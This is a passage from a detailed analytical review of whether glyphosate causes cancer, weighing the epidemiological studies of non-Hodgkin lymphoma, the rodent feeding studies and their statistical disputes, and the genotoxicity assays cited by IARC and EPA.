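The update is strong evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. About 37 per cent of the participants never completed the follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later pesticide use statistically. Those estimates add to the random error in people's answers, and random error can make a real relative risk of 1.3 look close to 1. Glyphosate use was also growing quickly during the years for which the researchers had to estimate it.

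Maria Leon and colleagues (2019) pooled the AHS with farming cohorts from France and Norway, in a consortium called AGRICOH. Among about 316,000 farmers there were 2,430 cases of NHL, and the relative risk for those who had ever used glyphosate was 0.95 (0.77 to 1.18). The French and Norwegian researchers mostly inferred pesticide use from the crops people grew, which is cruder than asking them. Because the pool includes the AHS, its result does not independently confirm Andreotti's.

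Newer case-control analyses have produced results closer to those of the cohort studies when comparing people who ever used glyphosate with people who never did. Manisha Pahwa and colleagues (2019) combined the Midwestern and Canadian studies in the North American Pooled Project, the dataset Aaron Blair had mentioned in his deposition. After adjusting for other pesticides, they found an odds ratio for NHL of 1.13 (0.84 to 1.51) among people who had ever used glyphosate. In 2022, De Roos and colleagues pooled ten case-control studies with more than 9,000 patients and found no substantial link between NHL and ever using glyphosate.

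### Counting only the heaviest users

Zhang and colleagues thought "ever used" was the wrong comparison because it puts a man who sprayed his fence line once in the same group as one who sprayed for weeks every year. If glyphosate causes NHL, the effect should be clearer among the heaviest users, so they took the most exposed group from each study that reported one. The combined relative risk was 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75). A press officer or a lawyer can easily describe that as "41 per cent more cancer".

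The table shows how the choice changes the average. Each percentage is a study's share of the weight, calculated from the published intervals. The first column is IARC's analysis, and the other two are by Zhang and colleagues.

| Study | Ever used | Highest exposure, with the 2005 AHS | Highest exposure, with the 2018 AHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHS | 1.1 (22%) | 0.8 (28%) | 1.12 (54%) |
| US Midwest | 2.1 (13%) | 2.1 (18%) | 2.1 (12%) |
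| Canada | 1.20 (40%) | 2.12 (23%) | 2.12 (15%) |
| Sweden, 1999–2002 | 1.51 (12%) | 2.36 (11%) | 2.36 (7%) |
| Sweden, 1987–92 | 1.85 (4%) | 1.85 (5%) | 1.85 (3%) |
| France | 1.0 (10%) | 1.0 (14%) | 1.0 (9%) |
| **Combined** | **1.3 (1.03–1.65)** | **1.45 (1.11–1.91)** | **1.41 (1.13–1.75)** |

Only three entries change between the first two columns, because the other three studies had no separate result for heavy users. The AHS figure goes down, but the Canadian and Swedish figures go up by more, so the average rises from 1.3 to 1.45. In the last column, the updated AHS has more than half the weight and lowers the average slightly.

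This approach is reasonable because combining light and heavy users dilutes any real effect, and researchers had already used the same method for benzene and formaldehyde. Zhang and colleagues also say they fixed their hypothesis in advance. The Canadian data appear to fit it, with an odds ratio of 1.00 for men who used glyphosate on one or two days a year and 2.12 for men who used it more often.

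But in the Swedish study, the switch also drops the adjustment for other pesticides. The figure of 1.51 for ever using glyphosate is adjusted, while the 2.36 for using it on more than ten days a year is not. The unadjusted figure for ever using it was 2.02, so more than half of the rise from 1.51 to 2.36 comes from dropping the adjustment. The Canadian 2.12 is not adjusted for other pesticides either. The adjustment matters most for frequent users, because they probably spray other pesticides often too.

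Pahwa and colleagues partly addressed that objection by adjusting for other pesticides. The odds ratio for using glyphosate on more than two days a year was still 1.73 (1.02 to 2.94). This is probably the best evidence for an effect in heavier users, but it comes from the same Midwestern and Canadian interviews, so any recall bias in them would affect it too.

The meaning of "highest exposure" also varied widely between studies. In the Canadian study, it meant using glyphosate three or more days a year. A farmer in the AHS could use it three days a year for a decade and still be well short of the top quarter on a simple count of lifetime days. If three days a year doubled the risk, there should have been many extra lymphomas in the AHS.

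The combined estimate also depends on which AHS figure is used. Because cancer takes time to develop, Andreotti and colleagues repeated their analysis with lags that ignored the most recent 5, 10, 15 or 20 years of use. Zhang and colleagues' main estimate uses the 20-year lag figure, a relative risk of 1.12 for the top quarter. With the unlagged figure of 0.87, the same calculation gives a combined estimate of 1.25, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.57.

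A long lag is defensible because it fits their hypothesis. But in a study that ended in 2013, a 20-year lag counts only spraying done before about 1993, when people used much less glyphosate. The lagged results also don't show risk rising steadily with use. When the researchers simply counted days of use, the clearest increase was among the people with the fewest days, at 1.52 (1.16 to 2.00), and the next two groups were slightly below 1.

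Most importantly, the average hides how much the results differ by study design. Combined without the AHS, the five case-control studies in the last column give 1.84 (1.33 to 2.55), compared with 1.12 (0.83 to 1.51) for the AHS. If both were measuring the same effect, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about three times in 100. So 1.41 is not a good estimate of anybody's risk. Either the case-control studies exaggerate the effect or the AHS misses it, and averaging does not show which.

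### NHL as a whole, its subtypes and acute myeloid leukaemia

For NHL as a whole, the human evidence for a link is weaker than it was in 2015. The large cohorts and the biggest case-control pool show little or no detectable difference in risk between people who have used glyphosate and people who never have. A moderate increase among the heaviest users is still possible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from case-control interviews about the 1980s and early 1990s, and the one large cohort with detailed exposure histories doesn't show it. A working group could still call this "limited evidence" because the definition is so broad, but that would be harder to justify than it was for IARC's group.

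NHL is a group of about 60 diseases, so a chemical might cause one of them without noticeably affecting the total. Researchers have looked for links with individual subtypes, but their findings don't agree. In the newer Swedish study, the clearest association was with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and its close relative, small lymphocytic lymphoma, with an odds ratio of 3.35 (1.42 to 7.89), not adjusted for other pesticides. French researchers found 0.4 for much the same diseases, based on two exposed cases. In the AGRICOH pool, the clearest association was with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, the most common subtype, at 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85), but the Swedish estimate for that subtype was only 1.22. The updated AHS showed no link with any subtype.

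Anyone who tests a dozen subtypes should expect an occasional raised result by chance, but a real effect should appear in the same subtype more than once. The large B-cell result deserves further study because it comes from pooled cohorts with many cases, while none of the other results is strong enough to act on.

An apparent link between glyphosate and multiple myeloma, which pathologists now count as a type of NHL, weakened on reanalysis and disappeared with more data. In 2015 IARC's working group noted roughly doubled risks in three case-control studies, none of them statistically significant. In the 2005 AHS analysis the relative risk was 1.1 after adjustment for age alone and 2.6 after full adjustment. Tom Sorahan reanalysed the data in 2015 and found the excess only among participants who had answered every question. His fully adjusted estimate, which included participants with missing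 answers, was 1.24. The AHS update had almost five times as many exposed myeloma cases and showed no link.

Acute myeloid leukaemia is a different kind of blood cancer and was not part of the original dispute. Earlier studies had grouped all leukaemias together and found no excess, with an odds ratio of 0.9 in Iowa and Minnesota and a relative risk of 1.0 in the 2005 AHS analysis. In the update, the top quarter of glyphosate users had a relative risk for acute myeloid leukaemia of 2.44 (0.94 to 6.32). The excess was similar when Andreotti and colleagues ignored recent use, and it was statistically significant with the 20-year lag. EPA's scientists had seen the update when they wrote that there was no evidence of a link with leukaemia, and that statement was too strong. But Andreotti and colleagues tested many cancers, so a single raised result is weak evidence until somebody finds it in another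 group of farmers.

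## Lifetime feeding studies in mice and rats

IARC needed strong animal evidence to call glyphosate a probable carcinogen, because it had found only limited evidence in people. It gave most weight to tumours in nine male mice. Five mice in one study had kidney tumours, and four in another had haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels. EPA and the EU's reviewers examined the same tumours and concluded that glyphosate had not caused them.

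### How the test works

A laboratory divides mice or rats into an undosed group and at least three dosed groups, each with about 50 males and 50 females. The dosed animals eat feed containing glyphosate for most of their lives, which means 18 to 24 months for mice and 24 months for rats. Pathologists examine every animal's organs for tumours, including those of animals that died early.

Groups of 50 are too small to reveal a small risk. If a chemical gave cancer to one mouse in 100, about 60 per cent of such groups would contain no case. Laboratories compensate by giving doses far above what people take in. Ideally, the top dose is the *maximum tolerated dose*, which makes the animals mildly ill without shortening their lives, except through tumours. Under EPA's guidelines, a laboratory need not exceed the *limit dose* of 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Glyphosate is so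 mildly toxic that two laboratories gave mice more than four times the limit dose without killing more of them than usual.

### Five kidney tumours

The kidney tumours come from the Monsanto study that EPA debated in the 1980s. Male mice ate about 160, 830 or 4,900 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day for two years. The laboratory first reported tumours in 0 of 49 undosed males, 0 of 49 on the low dose, 1 of 50 on the middle dose and 3 of 50 on the top dose. It classed all four tumours as adenomas, which are benign.

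In 1985 Monsanto hired a pathologist to re-examine the slides, who found a small adenoma in one of the undosed mice. EPA then asked for new slices of every male's kidneys. The report on those slices gave the original count, without the new tumour. IARC's working group later suggested that kidney tumours grow in an elongated shape, which might explain why a tumour can appear in some slices but not others.

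In 1986, a panel of pathologists examined all the slides without knowing which mice had eaten glyphosate. They accepted the tumour in the undosed mouse, which made the final count 1/49, 0/49, 1/50 and 3/50. They also reclassified three of the other tumours as carcinomas, which are malignant. The panel concluded unanimously that glyphosate had not caused the tumours. It noted that no mouse had more than one of them and that the males showed no other kidney damage attributable to glyphosate.

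IARC's group used the panel's own count but reached the opposite conclusion, mainly because the tumour is rare. In a published set of 725 undosed male mice of the same strain, CD-1, only one had a kidney tumour. The group also calculated a p-value of 0.034 for the *trend*, the tendency of tumours to become more common as the dose rises. When EPA ran a trend test on the same numbers in 2017, it got 0.065.

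IARC and EPA both used the Cochran–Armitage test, but in different forms. IARC's p-value matches the usual formula, which uses a bell-curve approximation that is unreliable with only five tumours. EPA used the exact form, which accounts for every way the five tumours could have been distributed among the 198 mice and gives a p-value of 0.065. Portier also used the exact form and got the same result.

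Without the single tumour in the undosed group, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.019. The trend's statistical significance therefore depends on a small growth that pathologists found in one set of slides but not in another.

### Four blood-vessel cancers

The haemangiosarcoma result is simpler because nobody disputes the count. In a 1993 study, groups of 50 male mice ate 0, 100, 300 or 1,000 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day. Four mice on the top dose had haemangiosarcomas, and none of the other 150 did.

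A *pairwise comparison* uses only the top-dose group and the undosed group. Suppose glyphosate had no effect and four of these 100 mice were going to get the cancer anyway. The chance that all four were in the top-dose group is

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 = 0.059.

This is Fisher's exact test, and the result is just above the conventional limit of 0.05. A trend test uses all 200 mice. The chance that all four cancers fell in the top-dose group is now

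50/200 × 49/199 × 48/198 × 47/197 = 0.004.

The cancers are the same in both calculations. The trend test gives a much smaller p-value because it also includes the 100 mice on lower doses, none of which had the cancer. The table gives the results for both tumours.

| Test | Kidney tumours | Haemangiosarcoma |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, top dose against undosed (Fisher) | 0.316 | 0.059 |
| Trend across all four groups, exact | 0.065 | 0.004 |
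| Trend across all four groups, as IARC calculated it | 0.034 | below 0.001 |

EPA's own figures for haemangiosarcoma are 0.053 and 0.003, because it left out mice that died in the first year. Both of IARC's mouse results are significant by the trend test it used, but neither is significant in a pairwise comparison. The EU's reviewers and EPA both cited the lack of pairwise significance as a reason to discount the trend.

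The lack of a statistically significant difference between dosed and undosed mice is a poor reason to dismiss a rare tumour. With 50 mice in each group and no tumours in the undosed one, the dosed group needs five tumours to bring the p-value below 0.05 (one-sided p = 0.028). In a study of this size, an agency that requires a significant difference between the two groups will therefore dismiss any cancer that affects four dosed mice, or 8 per cent, and no undosed ones.

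Requiring significance in both the trend test and the pairwise test also goes against EPA's own guidelines, under which "significance in either kind of test is sufficient" to reject chance as the explanation. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, a paper by scientists at a workshop on how agencies weigh evidence, makes this objection and adds that requiring both makes an agency more likely to miss a real carcinogen. EPA's scientists replied, in effect, that the guidelines are not a checklist and that they judge each p-value in light of everything else. They are entitled to do that, but they sometimes wrongly wrote as if a pairwise test that narrowly missed significance were evidence against the trend.

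EPA also noted that the haemangiosarcoma rate was flat until the top dose. With so few mice, that isn't surprising even if the risk rose in proportion to dose. If it rose from 0 to 8 per cent at 1,000 milligrams, the middle group would have had about one case on average, and none about 30 per cent of the time.

### Benign tumours in rats

IARC also noted increases in benign tumours in two studies of Sprague-Dawley rats, a common laboratory strain. In a 1990 study, adenomas of the insulin-producing part of the pancreas occurred in 1 of 58 males given no glyphosate, and in 8 of 57, 5 of 60 and 7 of 59 males at the low, middle and high doses. The corresponding counts in the older lifetime study, which used much lower doses, were 0 of 50, 5 of 49, 2 of 50 and 2 of 50. The 1990 study also found upward trends with dose in liver adenomas in males (2, 2, 3 and 7 in groups of 60) and thyroid adenomas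 in females (2, 2, 6 and 6).

In the 1990 rat study, after excluding animals that died early, EPA found significant pairwise differences in pancreatic tumours at the low dose (p = 0.018) and the top dose (p = 0.042), but no trend, because the low-dose rats had the most tumours. EPA discounted these tumours partly because there was no trend, yet it discounted the mouse tumours, which did show a trend, partly because there was no pairwise difference. It had a better reason for discounting the rat tumours, since the pairwise differences were no longer significant once it had adjusted for the number of tests.

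IARC's group acknowledged that none of these rat adenomas showed signs of developing into cancer. Its grade of "sufficient" therefore depended on the two mouse studies, where the increases included malignant tumours. The definition of "sufficient" doesn't require both studies to find the same type of tumour.

### Historical controls

Laboratories keep records of tumours in undosed animals from earlier studies, known as *historical controls*. The EU's reviewers and EPA used these records to argue that some increases in tumours were within the normal range.

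Their strongest case concerns malignant lymphoma, which is also the cancer at issue in the dispute over human risk. In a 2009 study of male CD-1 mice, the rate was 0 per cent in undosed mice and 2, 4 and 11 per cent at rising doses, with a trend p-value of 0.006. But in ten earlier studies at the same laboratory, the rate in undosed mice had ranged from 0 to 32 per cent and averaged 8.7 per cent. The top-dose rate was therefore close to average, and the undosed group's rate was unusually low.

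However, the study's own undosed mice are the best comparison, because they came from the same batch, ate the same feed and were examined by the same pathologists. The historical range is also a crude measure, since one unusual group can extend it to 32 per cent. EPA warns in its own guidelines against discounting a significant increase merely because it falls within that range. Critics of the EU assessment added that the only historical data it cited were a poor match for the mouse studies. Only one of the four studies definitely used the same substrain as the historical data, and that study was reported more than ten years after the data were compiled.

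Historical control data weaken the regulators' case on the kidney tumours. EPA wrote that the rate of kidney adenomas was within the laboratory's historical range of 0 to 3.3 per cent, which is true but leaves out the carcinomas. When both are counted, as the panel of pathologists recommended, the rate at the top dose is 6 per cent. Portier ran a trend test that takes historical rates into account and got a p-value of 0.008 instead of 0.065.

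### Very high doses

A high enough dose of a chemical can kill cells in an organ, and the cells that grow to replace them may become cancerous. Tumours that arise this way may have little relevance to lower doses. The EU's reviewers thought this could explain the trends in the mouse studies with the highest doses, and EPA gave less weight to any tumour that appeared only near or above the limit dose.

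The objection is partly convincing for the kidney tumours, because the top dose was nearly five times the limit. According to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a defence of the EU assessment by people who worked on it, males in that study already had lower body weight, enlarged liver cells and an overgrown bladder lining at the middle dose. But nobody reported damage and regrowth in the kidney itself.

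The objection fails for haemangiosarcoma. The same source lists no biologically relevant harm at the top dose of 1,000 milligrams. It also lists no harm at 810 milligrams, the top dose in the 2009 lymphoma study. EPA's guidelines allow laboratories to test up to 1,000 milligrams so that they have a fair chance of finding a carcinogen. It makes little sense to discount a tumour because it appeared at a dose the guidelines allow.

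A better approach is to judge whether a dose was excessive by its effects on the animals. *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to do this for a review at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. The reviewers would treat a dose as excessive if it caused marked weight loss, early deaths from causes other than tumours, or obvious signs of poisoning.

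### One sex, and no earlier stages

Female mice did not show the same pattern of tumours as males. In the 1993 study, haemangiosarcomas occurred in 0, 2, 0 and 1 of the 50 females in each group, in order of increasing dose, and no female in the Monsanto study had a kidney tumour. The EU's reviewers wanted a plausible biological reason why a carcinogen would affect only males, but did not have one.

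An increase in only one sex is a reason for doubt, but not a strong reason to dismiss the finding, because males and females differ in hormones and metabolism. Some evidence also suggests an effect on females' blood vessels. In a 1997 study, haemangiomas, the benign counterpart of haemangiosarcomas, occurred in 0 of 48 undosed females and in 0 of 47, 2 of 45 and 5 of 45 females at rising doses. The trend was significant (p = 0.002), and so was the difference between the top-dose and undosed groups (p = 0.024), even after EPA's adjustment. But the top dose was more than four times the limit.

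The regulators also noted the absence of pre-cancerous changes. Many cancers develop through stages, so a pathologist who finds tumours in some mice might expect to find abnormal but not yet cancerous cells in others. EPA reported none in any study with increased tumours. In the kidney study, the rate of one kind of inflammation rose from 10 per cent in undosed males to 22 per cent at the top dose, but EPA does not regard it as a precursor of this tumour. Critics replied that the absence of earlier stages is no reason to dismiss tumours that pathologists have seen.

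EPA weakened its case by adding that it saw "no evidence of progression to malignancy" for either kidney tumours or haemangiosarcomas. Three of the five kidney tumours were carcinomas, and haemangiosarcomas are malignant by definition. The phrase makes sense for the rat adenomas, but EPA's scientists seem to have applied it to every tumour.

### Whether other studies found the same tumours

The regulators' best argument is that a real effect should recur when different laboratories give similar doses to the same strain. EPA wrote that neither kidney tumours nor haemangiosarcomas occurred in any of the other five mouse studies it accepted.

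Two of those five were weak. In one, from 1973, pathologists microscopically examined only ten mice of each sex at each dose, and the top dose was 50 milligrams. Lunn and colleagues excluded it because EPA itself had suspected the laboratory of falsifying data. The other tested a different glyphosate salt, at 56 per cent purity, and Portier excluded it because he could not find tumour counts.

Portier's results also contradict EPA's statement. The table gives his exact trend p-values for male CD-1 mice, with doses in milligrams per kilogram a day. In the 1997 study, kidney tumours and haemangiosarcomas each have a p-value of 0.062, which is what two tumours would produce if both were in the top-dose group. EPA analysed only tumours that the original report or EPA's own reviewers had flagged, so by "not observed" it may have meant "not flagged".

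| Study | Top dose | Kidney tumours | Haemangiosarcoma | Malignant lymphoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 4,841 | 0.065 | 0.505 | 0.754 |
| 1993 | 988 | 0.981 | 0.004 | 0.087 |
| 1997 | 4,348 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.016 |
| 1999 | 7,470 | 0.005 | no data | no data |
| 2009 | 810 | no tumours | no tumours | 0.007 |
| **Pooled trend** | | **below 0.001** | **0.033** | **0.093** |
| Difference between studies | | 0.106 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

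To pool the studies, Portier used logistic regression. In his model, the probability that a mouse on a given dose in study *i* has a tumour is

e^(αᵢ + β × dose) / (1 + e^(αᵢ + β × dose)).

In the model, each study has its own background rate, set by αᵢ, but all share one slope, β. If glyphosate has no effect, β is zero. The "pooled trend" row gives the p-value for the hypothesis that β is zero. The last row gives the p-value for the hypothesis that the studies share a slope, and a low value means their slopes differ by more than chance would explain.

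For kidney tumours, the pooled evidence is strong and the studies are compatible with one another. But the three studies that point to an effect used top doses four to seven times the limit, and the most striking, from 1999, also had reduced survival among the top-dose males. The two studies that stayed within the limit show no increase. Taken at face value, these results mean that glyphosate causes kidney tumours in male mice at doses several times the limit. That is close to the view of JMPR, the international panel on pesticide residues, which said in 2016 that it could not exclude cancer in mice "at very high doses".

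The haemangiosarcoma evidence is less consistent than its pooled p-value suggests. In the 1993 study, four of 50 mice had the cancer at about 1,000 milligrams, but there was no sign of a trend in the 1983 study at nearly five times that dose. If glyphosate caused the cancer in one study, it is hard to see why it would not in the other.

The two 18-month studies show clear trends in lymphoma, while the two-year studies show little or none. Mice develop more lymphomas as they age, which could hide an effect in the longer studies. The trends in the shorter studies could also be due to chance. Portier counts lymphoma in male CD-1 mice among his strongest findings, but a pooled p-value of 0.093 is weak support for ranking it so high.

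The table leaves out a 2001 study because it used another strain, Swiss albino mice. In that study, 10, 15, 16 and 19 of the 50 males in each group had lymphomas as the dose rose. EPA and the EU's reviewers excluded the study because of a suspected viral infection, and viruses can cause lymphomas in mice. An infection that affected all the groups equally would not explain a rise with dose, but it would make the counts harder to interpret.

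### How many small p-values should chance produce?

In each study, pathologists look for dozens of tumour types in each sex. If a statistician tests them all, some will have p-values below 0.05 even if the chemical is harmless. Portier reported 37 significant findings in 13 studies. Suppose each study allowed 40 tests, or 520 in all. Chance alone would then give up to 26 results below 0.05 on average.

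The true number would be lower, because an exact test on a rare tumour seldom gives such a small p-value. With three tumours among four groups of 50, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if all three are in the top-dose group, which happens by chance 1.5 per cent of the time. But the findings also overlap. Portier tested adenomas, carcinomas and the two combined, so the same few animals can produce more than one small p-value. For example, a 2001 study found no liver carcinomas in male Wistar rats, so his adenoma test and his combined test counted the same tumours and both gave a p-value of 0.008.

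Kenny Crump and colleagues (2020) took ten of the studies, repeatedly shuffled the animals among the dose groups at random, and counted how many small p-values resulted. The real data did not differ enough from the shuffled data to persuade them that glyphosate was a carcinogen. They also found more evidence that tumour rates fell with dose than that they rose, and attributed IARC's different conclusion mainly to its failure to allow for the number of tests.

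Portier's tables also show some tumours decreasing with dose. For lung adenomas in female CD-1 mice, the pooled p-value for an increase is 0.996, which is strong evidence that these tumours became rarer as the dose rose. Nobody thinks glyphosate protects mice from lung tumours. If chance or a side effect of high doses, such as lower body weight, can produce a decrease this strong, it can also produce an equally strong increase.

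EPA also adjusted for multiple tests using the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which raises each p-value according to the number of tests and its rank among them. But its adjusted figures show that it corrected only for the two to four tests on one tumour type in one study. The p-value for the lymphoma trend in the 2009 study, for example, rose from 0.006 to 0.025 because EPA had also run pairwise tests on the same mice. The adjustment did not account for the dozens of other tumour types. Six trends were still significant after the adjustment, in the testes, liver and mammary gland of rats and in haemangiosarcomas, lymphomas and haemangiomas in mice.

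The best answer to the charge of picking out chance results is to check whether the same tumour increases in several studies, and one tumour did. Portier found significant trends in keratoacanthoma, a usually benign skin growth, in three of four studies of male Sprague-Dawley rats, with p-values of 0.042, 0.047 and 0.029. The fourth study used very low doses and had no such tumours. For a tumour chosen in advance, three or more significant results in four studies would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. The probability that at least one of several dozen tumours would show this pattern by chance is higher, perhaps one in 50. EPA should have covered keratoacanthomas in its detailed review of rat tumours, but did not.

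These animal studies fit IARC's category of "limited" evidence better than they fit either side's verdict. IARC called the evidence sufficient based on two mouse studies, but the result of one is not statistically significant under an exact test. EPA and the EU's reviewers were right to worry about chance and inconsistency, but they also relied on arguments that would clear almost any carcinogen that causes a rare tumour. The recurring kidney and skin tumours deserved more attention than they got.

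### The Ramazzini study

In June 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian cancer research centre, published the largest recent addition to the animal evidence, *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate*. Its researchers gave Sprague-Dawley rats either glyphosate or one of two formulations, Roundup Bioflow from the EU and RangerPro from the United States. Dosing began through the mother's drinking water on the sixth day of pregnancy and continued until the offspring were 104 weeks old.

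The rats received 0.5, 5 or 50 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day, far less than in the manufacturers' studies. The lowest dose is the EU's acceptable daily intake for people, and the highest is the level at which the EU expects no harm in animals. For all three substances, the researchers reported significant increases in benign or malignant tumours at several sites. Across the study, these included leukaemia and tumours of the skin, liver, thyroid, nervous system, kidney, bone and spleen. Most were types that occur in fewer than 1 per cent of undosed rats. Of the dosed rats that died of leukaemia, 40 per cent died before they were a year old.

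If the result is right, it matters more than anything in the older studies because it removes the objection about high doses. It would also be the first good animal evidence on formulations. The early leukaemia deaths are the most worrying detail, since a cancer that kills young animals is harder to attribute to old age.

But it fits badly with the earlier rat studies. Rats in several of those ate about 1,000 milligrams a day, 20 times the Ramazzini top dose, and Portier found no significant trend in leukaemia. Exposure before birth might explain the difference, because the manufacturers' rats were several weeks old when dosing began. Nobody can tell without a study that directly compares the two dosing schedules.

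The problem of multiple tests is at least as serious here. The study tested three substances at three doses in both sexes, making 18 dosed groups, and the researchers reported increases in 14 organs or tissues. They judged some of the increases against historical controls as well as the study's own undosed rats. The undosed rats may also have been exposed, because ordinary rodent feed probably contains traces of glyphosate, as Lunn and colleagues point out. These traces matter more when the test doses are low, although they would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

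EPA had earlier stopped relying on the institute's leukaemia and lymphoma results in assessing other chemicals, after outside pathologists questioned its diagnoses. Independent pathologists should therefore examine the leukaemia slides before anyone bases a classification on them.

None of the IARC, EPA or EU assessments in this dispute could take the study into account. The EU's agencies have its original data tables, according to Lunn and colleagues, whose own review was partly a response to the study. Lunn's team identified 20 rodent cancer studies of glyphosate and seven of formulations, and engaged outside statisticians to check the disputed methods, including Portier's pooling. The team originally planned to grade the animal evidence as a whole, but according to a note in the version of its protocol that went online in August 2026, it will instead publish journal papers on the evidence's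 strengths and gaps, without a grade.

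## Tests for DNA damage and oxidative stress

Cancer usually starts with changes to a cell's DNA, so researchers can test whether a chemical causes such changes without waiting two years for tumours. IARC's working group found "strong" evidence that glyphosate is genotoxic and that it causes oxidative stress. EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be genotoxic, and Germany's assessment called it "devoid of genotoxic potential". EPA found "no convincing evidence" that it causes mutations in animals that swallow it.

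These studies can't show that a chemical causes cancer in people, but they can make a weak association among farmers easier or harder to believe. Regulators also use them to set limits. If a chemical attacks DNA directly, regulators usually assume that even a tiny dose carries some risk. Otherwise, they look for a dose below which it does no harm.

### What the tests measure

The cheapest test, called the bacterial mutation test or Ames test, uses bacteria with a broken gene that they need to grow. Researchers add the chemical and count the colonies that appear, because each colony comes from a bacterium in which a mutation has repaired the gene. The test is good at finding chemicals that alter single genes but poor at finding ones that break chromosomes.

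A micronucleus test detects broken or stray chromosomes. When a damaged cell divides, a fragment may be left outside the nucleus and form a small extra nucleus, called a micronucleus, visible under a microscope. In tests on live mice, researchers usually examine young red blood cells from the bone marrow. These cells have already expelled their main nucleus, so a micronucleus is easy to see.

The comet assay detects broken DNA strands. Researchers embed cells in a gel and apply an electric current, which pulls loose DNA out of the nucleus in the shape of a comet's tail. The test is sensitive, but a cell may repair the breaks within hours or die of them, and neither outcome leads to cancer. EPA therefore sensibly gave strand breaks less weight than mutations and chromosome damage, and gave the most weight to studies of live mammals.

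Oxidative stress occurs when reactive forms of oxygen build up faster than a cell's defences can neutralise them. These molecules can damage DNA, but every cell produces some in normal metabolism.

### IARC's ten characteristics

IARC's working group sorted the mechanistic evidence by ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens, which scientists had compiled by looking at what the agents in Group 1 have in common. A carcinogen may react directly with DNA, damage it in other ways, or interfere with its repair. It may change how genes are switched on and off, cause oxidative stress or chronic inflammation, suppress the immune system, or act through hormone and other receptors. It may also make cells immortal, or alter their growth, death or supply of nutrients.

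The group found strong evidence for two of the ten, and only weak evidence that glyphosate affects receptors, cell growth or death, or immunity.

The list makes it harder for reviewers to consider only the mechanisms they already have in mind. But scientists drew it from known carcinogens, so it doesn't show how many harmless chemicals share the same properties. This matters most for oxidative stress, which many things cause. The EU's reviewers accepted that most of the oxidative stress studies were positive, but said this alone was no reason to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen.

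### Benbrook's count

The best-known explanation of the split is in Benbrook (2019), *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*. Charles Benbrook, a pesticide consultant, had been a paid expert witness since 2016 for people suing over Roundup and NHL. He disclosed this and said the lawyers had no part in the paper. He counted the individual tests, or assays, that IARC's monograph and EPA's 2016 issue paper cited, since a single study can contain several.

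EPA cited 95 assays that companies had commissioned, of which one (about 1 per cent) was positive. IARC's six main tables contained 118 assays, of which 83 (70 per cent) were positive. EPA's paper included only 51 of those 118, and 55 of the 67 it left out were positive. EPA also cited 109 assays that IARC didn't, of which seven were positive. Benbrook describes all 109 as company tests, which can't be right if there were only 95 company tests in total.

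The campaign site GMWatch reported the contrast as 1 per cent against 74 per cent in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach opposite conclusions* (2019). The 74 per cent figure is the share of positive results among all 211 published assays that either agency used. These include about 80 assays from the monograph's text, mostly of oxidative stress and sex hormones, so 70 per cent better represents IARC's evidence on DNA damage.

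The journal sent the paper to ten reviewers instead of the usual two to four, and all but one recommended publication. Its editor-in-chief then co-wrote a comment supporting the paper, an unusual step. *Some food for thought* (Hollert and Backhaus, 2019) called the paper "an important contribution", according to GMWatch. Hollert and Backhaus also recommended that researchers register toxicity studies in advance, as they do clinical trials, so that studies finding no effect don't disappear.

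Such missing results are a problem for the count itself. Academics find it hard to publish negative results, while companies submit theirs to regulators however uninteresting they are. Benbrook replies that about 27 per cent of the published assays were negative, but that figure doesn't show how many negative results went unpublished. He points out that nobody knows how many tests companies kept back either.

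The count also gives careful and careless tests equal weight, and includes an assay as positive if any dose gave a statistically significant result. Testing four doses of a harmless chemical separately gives up to a 19 per cent chance of at least one such result. These false positives would inflate the published figure, but they could not alone account for 70 per cent.

### Why company and published results differ

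Companies and academics mostly ran different tests. The table groups Benbrook's figures by type of test and combines those for pure glyphosate, formulations and AMPA, glyphosate's main breakdown product.

| Type of test | Company tests positive | Published tests positive |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation in bacteria | 0 of 51 | 1 of 7 |
| Gene mutation in mammals or their cells | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Visible chromosome damage | 0 of 9 | 13 of 18 |
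| Micronucleus | 1 of 29 | 14 of 26 |
| Strand breaks and similar DNA damage | 0 of 2 | 59 of 68 |
| **All** | **1 of 95 (1%)** | **89 of 122 (73%)** |

More than half of the company tests used bacteria, in which glyphosate almost never shows an effect. More than half of the published tests measured DNA strand breaks and similar damage, and nearly all tests of that kind are positive. EPA requires only one bacterial test of an active ingredient. Benbrook suspects that the additional ones added little except more negative results, though rival manufacturers also had to produce their own data.

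If the companies had run the same tests but got positive results as often as academics did with each type, about 34 of their 95 tests, or 36 per cent, would have been positive. The choice of tests therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap between 1 and 73 per cent.

For pure glyphosate, much of the rest of the gap may be chance. In micronucleus tests on live mammals, companies had positive results in 1 of 14 tests and academics in 2 of 6, a difference that could easily be chance. For formulations, companies had positive results in 0 of 15 tests of the same type and academics in 7 of 13, which chance doesn't explain. Some of the published tests may have used animals other than mammals, although Benbrook's table labels them as mammalian. The two groups may also have used different products, doses or dosing methods.

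Benbrook gives the choice between pure glyphosate and formulations as one of his three main reasons for the agencies' disagreement. EPA put the formulation studies in an appendix and gave them little weight, so it fully considered only 27 of IARC's 118 assays. But the choice explains little of the difference in positive results, since 67 per cent of the published tests of pure glyphosate were positive, against 75 per cent for formulations.

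The choice of species also explains some of the low overlap between the agencies. Of IARC's 118 assays, 64 used fish, plants, bacteria or other non-mammals, or their cells. EPA cited 11 of those, and 40 of the 54 that used mammals or their cells. DNA damage in fish is some evidence of a hazard, because all animals have DNA, but it is weaker evidence about people, particularly when the fish were exposed to a formulation containing surfactants.

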